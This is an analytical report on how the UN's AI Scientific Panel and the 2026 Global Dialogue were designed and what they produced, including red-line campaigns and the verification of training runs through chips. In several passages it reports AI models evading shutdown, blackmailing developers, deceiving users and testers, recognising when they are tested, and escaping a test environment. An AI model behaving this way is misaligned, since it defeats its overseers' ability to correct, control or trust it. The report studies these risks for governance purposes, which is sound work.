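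States also had to decide how often the Panel should report. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long between yearly reports, or two to three times as long between reports issued every six months.

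A panel that recommends policy could help a small ministry with no AI specialists. But governments would have more reason to dispute the wording of its reports, which is why the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids recommending policy. The last choice was whether the panel should study all of AI or only its most serious risks.

In the zero draft of 19 March, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain proposed two committees. The General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40 people, and the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to oversee the reports. The experts would choose research areas and set up working groups.

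### The Oxford proposal

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) wanted a panel that scientists would respect and governments would use. They dated the revised version 28 April, four days after the third reading of the zero draft and four days before the next, so delegates could have used it while the text could still change.

They proposed four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each. The groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts on the economy and society, access to AI, and sustainable development. The first group would agree on a definition of risk that includes malicious use, malfunction and loss of control, and suggest thresholds for judging how capable or risky a system is. They proposed the other three partly because many governments care more about those subjects, and partly because the subjects need different kinds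 of expertise.

Thresholds would be useful to a government that wants to regulate dangerous models but cannot test them. They fit less well with the authors' wish for "objective and technocratic" work. Scientists can measure how often a model copies itself to another server, but deciding how often is too often depends on how much risk people will accept.

Morse and colleagues proposed open nominations for the main expert committee. The Secretary-General's digital office would set criteria and recommend a list of candidates, and a council of 40 member states would approve the list. Some seats would go to specialists, so that the chair of each working group knew its subject.

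The committee would exclude current employees of companies and governments, and consultants they pay significant sums. Former employees could join. The authors thought this rule was necessary for scientific credibility. But it does not mention shares, so a researcher who had left an AI company but still owned part of it might qualify. A strict reading could also exclude professors in countries where university staff are state employees.

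To avoid losing too much knowledge, each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society. The expert committee would also meet an industry council and a civil society council at least three times a year. The authors argued that companies might share more information if the UN asked for it regularly.

Each working group would publish a report and an update six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics. The expert committee would combine these into a yearly report in time for the Global Dialogue. Under the proposal, the groups would release their work as public drafts as soon as they had approved it, and would include every credible scientific position. Both rules would help if a group gave an early warning about losing control of AI, because governments could not delay the draft, and scientists who doubted the danger could have their view included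 without the warning being removed.

Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent to the yearly report, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 states voted. A few governments could therefore not delete a passage they disliked. In the climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, which gives each of them much more power over the wording.

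But the authors overlooked that their rule would also require two-thirds to approve the whole report, so 14 states could block it. Those states might not have the votes to remove a paragraph on loss of control, but they could threaten to reject the whole report unless the experts removed the paragraph themselves.

### What other groups asked for

The UN accepted written comments through an online form from 1 to 21 February, according to its *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. A web search found no comments on the Panel from the Simon Institute or the Future of Life Institute, though either may have submitted some through the form.

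Some groups that focus mainly on other issues asked for things that would also matter in a catastrophe. According to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*, members of that forum, including IT for Change and Derechos Digitales, wanted the UN to exclude "industry-backed actors". This is similar to the Oxford rule but could exclude more people, since many university laboratories take company money.

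*Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025), written by a group working on AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, called for the Panel to make recommendations and give unsolicited advice. The right to give such advice would have restored part of the early-warning role that states had dropped from the Compact.

### One broad assessment or two

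Some of the first proposals for a scientific panel covered only safety. In October 2023, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, suggested one modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was a co-author, so people who ran AI companies helped design the body that would assess their products.

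Days later, governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. Its advisory panel had nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

The UN then had to decide whether to produce something similar. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and the Oxford Martin initiative gathered experts to discuss how the various bodies could work towards scientific agreement on AI's risks. In the resulting paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that this question had received surprisingly little public discussion. It also warned that AI's effects are harder to measure than those of climate change and more closely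 tied to national strategic interests.

The UN could produce a single assessment of all AI issues, or a broad assessment while a separate group of scientists reported faster on advanced AI alone.

A single assessment is more likely to hold most governments' attention. A minister in Lusaka may have little use for a report on whether frontier models deceive their testers, but may read a chapter on it in a report that also covers farming, jobs and local languages. Some evidence is also relevant to several subjects. For example, if AI agents can work for days without supervision, that affects both employment and loss of control. A single report would also stop governments from picking whichever of two official assessments suited them.

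The main arguments for a second report are depth and speed. A broad assessment has limited space for loss of control because it also covers dozens of other subjects, and experts on education or health have to agree to its sentences about deceptive models. A dispute over one chapter can also delay the rest. A separate team could publish as soon as it had evidence. But it would probably have fewer members from poorer countries, and its findings might carry less weight there. It would also need many of the same specialists as the broad assessment.

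As a compromise, Morse and colleagues wanted Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped produce the first International AI Safety Report, to provide a vice-chair for the UN group on capabilities and risks. That report and the UN's could then share evidence, and even merge if governments wished.

States chose a broad UN panel, and the safety report continued alongside it with no formal link. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the Panel. The Panel's preliminary report repeatedly cites the safety report, including on developers' control over safety testing and on the risks of open models. The Panel had three months to write, and it might have produced much less on these subjects without the safety report.

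This is good evidence for keeping the narrower report. But a government can learn little from the two reports' agreement on such points, since the Panel partly relied on the other report and the same person helped to lead both.

Safety groups have also had a more direct role in the narrower *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose contributors include Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research.

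### From the zero draft to the resolution

Negotiators issued five revisions between May and August. In the first, dated 15 May, they replaced the two committees with a single 40-member panel. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a 20-person appointment committee would choose its members. States would nominate and elect half of that committee, and the Secretary-General would appoint the rest. This draft moved away from the Oxford plan, which had been revised less than three weeks earlier. The adopted text is simpler and closer to that plan, because the Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them.

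Negotiators also cut some words that mattered to the safety groups. The business organisation ICC (2025) quotes the zero draft's description of the Panel's work, which included AI's "capabilities" and "timely and adaptive outputs". Neither phrase is in the adopted mandate, under which the Panel is to assess "opportunities, risks and impacts" by analysing existing research. The Panel can still study capabilities, because judging a risk requires knowing what a system can do. The reference to existing research is more restrictive, because the Panel cannot analyse a company's undisclosed finding that its model resists shutdown.

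The military exclusion became stricter as the talks went on. The second revision of the UN General Assembly draft mentioned the non-military domain only to describe the Compact. The third added that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. In the fourth, negotiators extended the exclusion to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the final text kept that wording.

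The table compares the requests with the resolution the UN General Assembly adopted. The request for policy advice came from the Umeå researchers, and the rest came from the Oxford paper.

| Subject | Request | Resolution 79/325 (paragraph) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 15–20 experts, with 60–80 more in four working groups | 40 members (1), with working groups "as needed" (1c) | Adopted in weaker form |
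| Selection | Open nominations; the Secretary-General proposes a list and a council of states approves it | Open call; the Secretary-General proposes a list and the Assembly appoints (3) | Adopted |
| Conflicts of interest | No current ties to industry or government on the main committee | Candidates disclose their interests (2); no UN employees (3) | Adopted in weaker form |
| Mandate | Risks that include misuse and loss of control, with possible thresholds | "Opportunities, risks and impacts" (1a) | Adopted in weaker form |
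| Policy advice | Recommendations and unsolicited advice | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" (1a) | Absent |
| Yearly report | In time for the Global Dialogue | The same (1a, 1e) | Adopted |
| Faster reports | Every six months, and on urgent topics | Thematic briefs when the Panel thinks them necessary (1a) | Adopted in weaker form |
| Government approval of reports | 40 states may amend and must approve | The Assembly hears updates up to twice a year (1d) | Absent |
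| Outside advice | Standing councils for industry and civil society | The Panel may consult experts informally (1c) | Adopted in weaker form |
| Link to AI safety institutes | A vice-chair from Britain's institute | Nothing | Absent |
| Budget | The council of states makes recommendations | Existing UN resources (10) and voluntary donations (11) | Absent |

The match on selection is weak evidence of the Oxford paper's influence, because the zero draft already gave the Secretary-General a large part in choosing experts, and the same office had just put together the Advisory Body.

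States rejected the part of the Oxford plan that would have given them the most power over the text. The Panel can publish a finding without asking any government. That probably suits the safety groups better than the Oxford plan, though governments may find it easier to ignore a report they had no part in.

States do have other ways to put pressure on the Panel. Members serve for three years, and paragraph 12 of the resolution allows states to reconsider the Panel's terms of reference when they review the Compact, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Panel also has no guaranteed budget of its own. It thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money or help in kind, though the resolution requires such contributions to be public.

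### How independent are the members?

The Secretary-General received more than 2,600 applications for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026. The United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, have two members each, the most the resolution allows. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

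The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists backgrounds that include the private sector and government, so the Panel is open to the kinds of people the Oxford authors wanted to keep off the main committee. Members must declare that they will not take instructions from any government or other source. This would stop a company from telling a scientist what to write, but it does not address the scientist's own interest in the company's success.

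Disclosure could deal with some of that. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members must keep the information up to date. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish this information, so the public can learn that a foundation paid for part of the Panel's work without learning whether a member owns shares in an AI developer.

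Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel has not settled how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. They think that without independence, the Panel would be hard to distinguish from the many interest groups in AI governance. The criticism is fair, and the Panel could easily begin to address it by publishing its members' interests.

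### Loss of control in the preliminary report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. It gave loss of control far more attention than states had in the Compact. In the executive summary, it warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It does not mention extinction, although Ressa spoke of risks "to our species" in the press release from the United Nations (2026).

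The Panel is mostly concerned about AI agents, which plan and act towards goals with little supervision. It wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that current oversight does not reliably catch a system that hides its abilities or intentions. It added that some models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

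According to the United Nations report, laboratory experiments have shown AI systems violating safety instructions to avoid shutdown. The Panel does not estimate how often they would do so in ordinary use. In one passage on models that lie and cheat to avoid shutdown, it relies on a 2024 survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues, which came out before most of the systems the Panel was assessing.

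The Panel also worried about AI that helps build better AI. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. The figure is a poor measure of that effect, because code is only part of research and people may still have to find and fix the AI's mistakes. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on tasks of eight hours. The Panel noted that systems had improved since those results.

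The Panel described possible responses that safety groups had asked for, including incident databases, monitoring after release, and better ways to examine what happens inside a model. It also wrote that without independent testing, assurance of safety largely depends on the goodwill of developers, much as the Future of Life Institute had argued in 2023. These ideas were common among researchers by then, so the Panel could have found them outside the submissions.

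### Catastrophic misuse

The Panel had concrete evidence on cyberattacks. It described how advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, had found serious flaws in widely used software, one of which had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The best success rate on a test in which AI agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software, so these figures are better evidence of how fast the skill is growing than of who will benefit.

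The Panel was much less certain about biological weapons. It wrote that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered pathogens, but that it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the size of this danger or the conditions under which someone could deliberately start a pandemic. A government could reasonably take this as grounds for more testing and stricter screening of DNA orders, but not as a forecast.

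The military exclusion also limits what the Panel can study. It can examine how a terrorist group might use AI to make a virus, but it considers chemical and biological misuse outside its mandate where it concerns the military domain, even though a virus from a state laboratory could kill as many people. As in the Compact, the exclusion also covers autonomous weapons, so the UN's main scientific assessment of AI omits an important setting for loss of control.

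### How the Panel words uncertainty

The climate panel gives some of its words a numerical meaning. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%. The AI Panel has no such scale and gives no probability for loss of control or a catastrophic attack. It mostly uses "may" and "could", which might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

Its wording also varies within the report. In the executive summary, reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", but in the governance section they "remain underdeveloped". The first phrase suggests that no such methods exist, while the second suggests that some exist but need improving. The difference would matter to a minister deciding whether to allow such systems in a power grid.

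In a chapter on gaps in the evidence, the Panel lists what it does not know about jobs, productivity, the environment and other subjects. Loss of control is not on that list, which the Panel describes as a set of examples. The omission could mean that members were fairly confident about the subject, or only that they did not think to add it. They affirmed "broad" agreement with the report, and no member had to endorse every point. The Oxford authors had wanted a panel to set out opposing scientific views, but the members did not set out any on loss of control.

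In the United Nations press release, Bengio said more cautiously that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true but of limited use to governments, because scientists can rarely guarantee that a powerful technology is safe. Governments also need to know whether the danger is large enough to justify delaying a useful system.

The Panel also seems to have worked in haste. It reports a "1,000% surge" in monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser, from 20–30 to 423, but that is an increase of about 1,300% to 2,000%. Such errors do not affect the main findings, but critics could use them to cast doubt on the rest. They also suggest that publishing reports every six months without more staff would risk further mistakes.

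The ban on prescribing policy has been fairly loose in practice. The Panel wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, which is close to recommending new laws. It also called a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". The resolution did not include the Umeå researchers' request for recommendations, but the Panel has partly met it.

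### Could outside groups submit evidence?

The Panel does not mention any public call for evidence in its account of how it wrote the preliminary report. Members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Staff at the United Nations University and rapporteurs from several UN bodies helped with the drafting. Outside groups could publish research that members might cite, or approach members directly, since the resolution allows informal consultation. But the resolution gives nobody a right to comment on a draft. The climate panel, by contrast, opens its drafts to any expert who registers, and its authors have to respond to the comments.

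Personal connections may have mattered more than formal submissions. Morse and colleagues thank Kevin Kohler for feedback on their white paper, and a person of the same name is one of three people credited with editing and drafting support for the Panel's report. Ideas could have passed between the two groups this way, but the shared name doesn't show that any did.

The Panel described the preliminary report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts. It also promised to take account of the outcomes of the Global Dialogue, so a group can reach the Panel indirectly by getting a point into the Co-Chairs' Summary. The Panel plans thematic briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. It does not name loss of control as a topic, though it can add others. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, when states begin the review that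 could change its terms of reference.

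## Submissions to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 2026

In the spring of 2026 the UN asked governments and other interested parties what its first Global Dialogue on AI should achieve. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) recommended a common way to audit AI systems, compulsory reports from frontier developers, and chips that record how companies use them. Several human rights groups asked for red lines, but mostly on issues other than those that concern loss-of-control campaigners. In September the Co-Chairs identified four areas of convergence, which mention neither red lines nor loss of control.

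### Ten answers of 300 words

The Co-Chairs invited input in a letter of 18 March, according to the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The deadline was just before midnight in New York on 30 April, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input*. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), by the Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, reproduces the form's eleven main questions. For one, respondents chose up to four of the seven themes in resolution 79/325. The other ten allowed up to 300 words each, for a total of 3,000.

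The UN asked what would make the Dialogue a success, which issues the seven themes missed, how gaps in governance affected the respondent's country or sector, and which existing initiatives the Dialogue should build on. Three questions were about participation, including whose voices were missing and which meeting formats would work best. The UN did not ask about severe risks. The Advisory Body's 2024 form had a heading for risks, but in 2026 groups worried about catastrophe had to raise it in answers to other questions.

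The Co-Chairs also rearranged the themes while people were still writing their submissions. CCG Delhi, the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, wrote jointly with the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors. They noted that the Co-Chairs had released a draft grouping the themes into four clusters after the form came out. According to the UN, one cluster covered both "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and the interoperability of countries' rules, while human oversight went into the cluster on human rights. Whether engineers can still shut down a powerful system could be discussed in either session, so it could easily be left out of both.

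### Loss of control as a transfer of autonomy

CFG's *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the main problem as the "ungoverned transfer of autonomy from humans to systems" that are opaque, unaccountable and hard to reverse. It does not contain the terms "loss of control", "catastrophic" or "existential". CFG wanted participants in the Dialogue to ask how much autonomy each system has relative to its users, and whether anyone governs that level of autonomy.

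This wording lets people with different worries discuss the same problem. A welfare ministry transfers autonomy when its staff stop checking automated decisions, and an AI company does so when it lets an agent change its own code without review. But "transfer" suggests that somebody hands the autonomy over. It fits a gradual loss of control, in which people delegate more each year until they cannot take the work back. It fits less well when a model suddenly copies itself to an outside server without permission.

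CFG proposed measuring the "autonomy gap", the difference between the autonomy a law allows an AI system and the autonomy the system has in practice. For example, a law might allow an AI system to advise on benefit claims but require a caseworker to decide each one. If the caseworker accepts 98% of the system's recommendations within ten seconds, the system is in effect making the decisions, and the gap is large.

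CFG said that it already measures such gaps with its Enforcement Tracker, but it describes the tracker as a record of public enforcement actions under EU laws such as the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. A fine shows that a regulator found a violation, but not how much a system does without supervision. If regulators are inactive, the tracker will have few entries however large the gap is. To measure loss of control, a government would need other data, such as how long an agent works between human approvals, what it can change or spend in that time, and how quickly its operator can stop it.

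### Audits, company data and safety institutes

CFG wanted the Co-Chairs' Summary to commit to an intergovernmental expert group on common audit methods before the second Dialogue in May 2027. The methods would cover AI's effects on people's thinking, security and work. Governments would report their autonomy gaps every year, and the UN would publish the findings in a registry. This reporting would be modelled on the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine one another's human rights records.

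The Summary could not commit governments to any of this, but states could create the group through a General Assembly resolution. CFG favoured such resolutions because they would let most countries proceed even if a great power objected.

CFG wrote that "[v]oluntary commitments are not enough" and that the Dialogue should require frontier developers to submit data on their systems' autonomy and capabilities, as companies do with financial reports. This goes further than Apollo Research's 2024 proposal, which relied on developers to volunteer information about accidents. Financial reporting works because national law requires it, auditors check the accounts, and regulators can punish false statements. The Dialogue has none of these powers. It could at most help governments agree on what the reports should contain, and each government would then have to make them compulsory.

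CFG also wanted to connect the testing protocols of national AI safety institutes to UN reporting, since the institutes can evaluate models and the UN cannot. It cited Britain's institute, which tests frontier models before release under agreements with leading developers. CFG did not say whether the UN would receive full results or only summaries. Full results might reveal a company's secrets or show criminals how to misuse the model.

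CFG also asked for a reporting line to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs because it thought machines were gaining autonomy fastest in defence, but resolution 79/325 excludes military AI from the Dialogue's mandate. Another request, far from the Dialogue's usual subjects, was for a working note on "intergenerational reversibility", meaning whether later generations could undo today's decisions about AI. Of CFG's requests, this came closest to the concern about future people that some philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute had expressed.

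### How chips could help to verify a training run

CFG gave "hardware-enabled mechanisms" as an example of a practical solution. These are features in AI chips that would send "tamper-evident telemetry on training runs" to neutral verifiers. Telemetry is data that a device measures and transmits automatically. CFG did not set out a design, but a scheme of this kind could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret digital key into each chip and records who buys it.
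2. While the chip trains a model, a protected part of it counts the calculations and notes which other chips are working on the same job.
3. At set intervals, the chips also compute a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes whenever the model's weights change but does not reveal them.
4. Each chip signs its records with its key and adds a fingerprint of the previous record. Anyone who edits or deletes a record breaks the chain, and the verifier can see the break.
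5. The data centre sends the records to the verifier, who checks the signatures and adds up the calculations.
6. The verifier compares the total with what the developer declared. In case of doubt, the developer repeats a short part of the training under observation, and the verifier checks that it produces the recorded fingerprint.

Suppose governments require developers to declare any training run of more than 10^26 operations. A data centre with 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, performs about 6.9 × 10^23 operations a day and would take about 145 days to reach the threshold. If the developer reports a 60-day run, but the records show the same chips training one model for 150 days, the verifier has good evidence of an undeclared run above the threshold.

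Such records could support the "conditional commitments" that researchers had suggested to the Advisory Body in 2024, in which countries agree to pause if a developer passes a threshold. Countries could check on each other without seeing the companies' models. The concentration of the chip industry would also help. CFG pointed out that TSMC makes most of the advanced chips used for AI and NVIDIA controls most of the market for AI accelerators, so only a few companies would have to change their products.

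The scheme would still have large gaps. Chips already in use would not report unless their owners could add the feature. If 5,000 of the 20,000 chips in the example sent no reports, the verifier could not tell whether the owner had switched them off or disabled their reporting, and someone would have to visit the site to check. A government might also refuse foreign chips that report on its own laboratories.

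Even perfect records would show only how much training took place, not whether the resulting model deceives its testers, and they would be of little help if a model escaped after training. CFG compared the mechanisms with IAEA inspections, which use seals and cameras that reveal tampering. But IAEA inspectors can also investigate a broken seal on site, and no international inspector has that right at an AI data centre.

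### The Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and the campaign for red lines

A web search for responses to the call found none from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Simon Institute or The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The search did not cover the UN's collection of written submissions, so any of the three may have sent one. FLI and The Future Society published other documents on the Dialogue's questions.

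The Future of Life Institute's *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published two weeks before the meeting, gives delegations facts organized by the four clusters. It makes no specific request on red lines, thresholds, incident reporting or verification. It lists at least 44 documented cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent used deception to hide what it had done, and in five the deception could have fooled the user even on closer review.

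FLI also told delegates that AI agents could succeed half the time at some software tasks that take a person almost 17 hours. METR, the research group that produced the estimate, has called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The 44 cases are more relevant to loss of control, but they don't show how common the problem is, because the number of times people used such agents is not given.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on expert meetings on two priorities. One was to find diplomatic routes to "measurable and enforceable" thresholds for red lines. The other was to work out which institutions the world needs to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents, building on the OECD's work on incident monitoring.

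The Future Society also manages the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* with the French Center for AI Safety. It was launched at the UN in September 2025, and its signatories urge governments to agree on red lines with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. The signatories include both co-chairs of the Scientific Panel, FLI's president Max Tegmark, and more than 90 organisations. CFG signed too, although its submission to the Dialogue does not mention red lines.

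The campaign suggested that the Dialogue consult scientists, companies and civil society on clear and verifiable red lines and set them out in an outcome document in July. A General Assembly resolution or a statement by willing governments could then start negotiations on a treaty. The campaign also wanted an independent technical body, modelled on the IAEA, to check whether AI systems complied. The plan went well beyond the Dialogue's mandate to discuss and share experience, and two days in Geneva left little time for it.

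### Two meanings of "red lines"

The campaign gives examples of two kinds of restriction but does not endorse a fixed list. Some would limit how people use AI, such as a ban on letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others would limit what AI systems can do, such as a ban on companies developing systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human permission, or systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

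Rights groups focused on how AI is used. In Global Partners Digital's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026), six organisations, including the Nigerian digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, asked for red lines, standards for human oversight and human rights checks throughout an AI system's life. They cited mass surveillance and discriminatory automated decisions as examples of present harms. The Global South Alliance wanted agreed definitions of red lines based on human rights, and a shared understanding of how to impose moratoria on systems that pose unacceptable risks.

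Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reserves red lines for systems whose purpose is inherently harmful, so that no safeguard is enough. Social scoring, in which an authority rates people's behaviour and treats them accordingly, meets this test. A model that escapes its operators does not, because the danger comes from a failure of safeguards, which under this definition would call for better design or oversight. The groups were therefore using "red lines" for two kinds of rule, one against harmful purposes and the other against systems that may be dangerous whatever their purpose.

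The difference narrowed after the Dialogue. On 31 July, five civil society coalitions, including the Global South Alliance, published a joint list of uses they wanted the Co-Chairs' Summary to name as candidates for prohibition or a moratorium. The list appears in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The table compares it with the campaign's examples and those Global Partners Digital gave just before the Dialogue.

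| Prohibition | Safety campaign | Global Partners Digital | Five coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that copies itself without permission | Yes | No | No |
| AI that nobody can shut down at once | Yes | No | No |
| AI that helps to make weapons of mass destruction | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI that kills without meaningful human control | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mass surveillance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social scoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
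| Manipulation of people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive policing | No | Yes | No |

None of these lists is meant to be complete, so a "no" does not mean a group opposed the prohibition. Paradigm Initiative signed both the safety campaign's call and the rights groups' submission, but only the safety campaigners named the two prohibitions closest to loss of control.

The safety campaigners had also given surveillance less attention than their examples suggest. They reported that the same six subjects came up at each of their workshops. These included loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and children's safety, but not surveillance or social scoring.

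Many groups called for red lines, and a delegate could easily have overestimated how much they agreed. A ban on social scoring, for example, would not address a model that resists shutdown. Several of the safety campaigners' examples, such as nuclear command and autonomous weapons, concern military uses, which the Dialogue could not discuss.

### Should the Dialogue move beyond frontier risks?

Some respondents thought the UN should pay less attention to the most extreme dangers of advanced AI. Bryson, in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, wanted "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". She asked the UN to treat AI as an artefact, and usually a product, for which people owe due diligence and bear legal liability. She also warned that overly centralised governance makes it easier for companies to capture their regulators. She wanted countries to be free to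 police different harms.

CCG Delhi and GNI wanted the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. They gave the example of exploitative conditions for people who label data for AI companies, many of them women in poorer countries. The Global South Alliance also criticised a narrow focus on "AI safety" at earlier summits and wanted governance to start from people's experience rather than "hypothetical future risks".

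These groups had a good practical reason to object. Discussing extinction at a two-day meeting leaves delegates less time to discuss exploited workers, who are already suffering.

Safety campaigners reply that the risks are no longer hypothetical. The Global Call's organisers point to AI systems that have deceived people or resisted control, and to leading companies that rate their newest models' potential for biological misuse as medium to high. The Scientific Panel also warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. This evidence supports the campaigners' reply fairly well, since some of the behaviour has already happened. But because a deceptive answer in a laboratory test is still far from a catastrophe, the evidence is less persuasive about which risks to prioritise.

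The campaign also cites a forecast that AI systems might be able to spread across the internet by themselves as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

Bryson's objection is partly about wording. She wrote that AI "must express the intentions of its operators" so that people can hold the operators to account. A system that evades its operators would fail that requirement, so a rule against AI that nobody can shut down would fit her position even if she rejects the language of existential threat. The substantive disagreement is over whether liability is enough, since no company could pay for a catastrophe. Her warning about regulatory capture is a stronger objection, because companies would have a strong incentive to influence a single global body that verified their systems.

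CCG Delhi and GNI asked for shared frameworks for incident reporting, risk assessment and auditing, much as safety groups had done since 2023. Incident reports would help most with loss of control if they included near misses, as Apollo had wanted.

### What the Co-Chairs' Summary said

More than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. eTrade for all reported that panellists in the safety session said current safety systems often lack evidence, transparency and enough human oversight, and that safeguards are needed after training as well as during it. However, safety is hard to find in the Summary's main conclusions.

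UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which the Co-Chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI "holds significant promise" for development if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- "Persistent divides" in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle".
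- "[N]o single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", so countries need to cooperate and make their approaches interoperable.

Three of these areas match three of the Dialogue's clusters. The fourth covers interoperability, which was half of the cluster on safe AI, but no area is devoted to the other half, safety. Human oversight, which was part of the human rights cluster, is also missing. The four areas are closer to the priorities of governments, which ranked capacity-building first in their written input, than to those of most other respondents, who put safety first.

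The Co-Chairs had engaged with the subject. Before the meeting, one of them, Rein Tammsaar, called for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight", according to the South African technology site IT-Online. They had also taken part in a multistakeholder meeting that debated how to put red lines into practice under human rights law, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together, Multistakeholder Convening on AI Governance*. The most likely explanation is that they heard concern about safety but too little agreement on what to do about it.

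The grades below apply only to the four areas of convergence. The Summary's longer account of the discussions may record more individual views.

| Request | Grade | What the four areas contain |
|---|---|---|
| A common audit method | Adopted in weaker form | Interoperable approaches, with no method or expert group |
| Compulsory capability data from developers | Absent | Nothing |
| Chip-level verification | Absent | Nothing |
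| Links with AI safety institutes | Adopted in weaker form | More coherence among "existing initiatives" in general |
| Red lines on loss of control and weapons | Absent | Nothing |
| Red lines on surveillance and social scoring | Absent | Respect for human rights, but no prohibition |
| Shared incident reporting | Absent | Nothing |
| Standards for human oversight | Absent | Nothing |
| Human rights checks throughout an AI system's life | Adopted in weaker form | Human rights "must be considered" |
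| Capacity-building | Adopted | Sustained investment and cooperation |

The grade for safety institutes is generous, since the wording could refer to almost any AI initiative. The five coalitions had also asked the Co-Chairs to make a precautionary approach the baseline for developing and deploying AI. Under the first area, people weigh opportunities against risks, which is closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis than to precaution.

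Rights groups had little more success than safety groups with their more specific requests. The Co-Chairs endorsed human rights in general but did not name any use of AI that governments should prohibit.

### The rights chief's call and the next Dialogue

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, went much further than the Co-Chairs. On 7 September, the day before the Summary came out, he told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He urged countries that host AI developers or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines, and wanted independent verification so that companies would not just report on themselves.

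Türk also gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful", a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Both examples concern what a system does, like the safety campaigners' red lines on self-copying and shutdown. Türk is the UN's chief human rights official, so his examples were some evidence that loss of control and human rights are not rival subjects.

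The first example became less remote after the Dialogue. The Next Web notes that in July OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some respondents had called such risks hypothetical in April.

Neither Türk nor the Human Rights Council could force governments to act. In September, governments had still not reached the kind of international agreement the Global Call wanted by the end of the year. The EU already bans some uses of AI, including social scoring, but its bans do not limit how capable a system may be.

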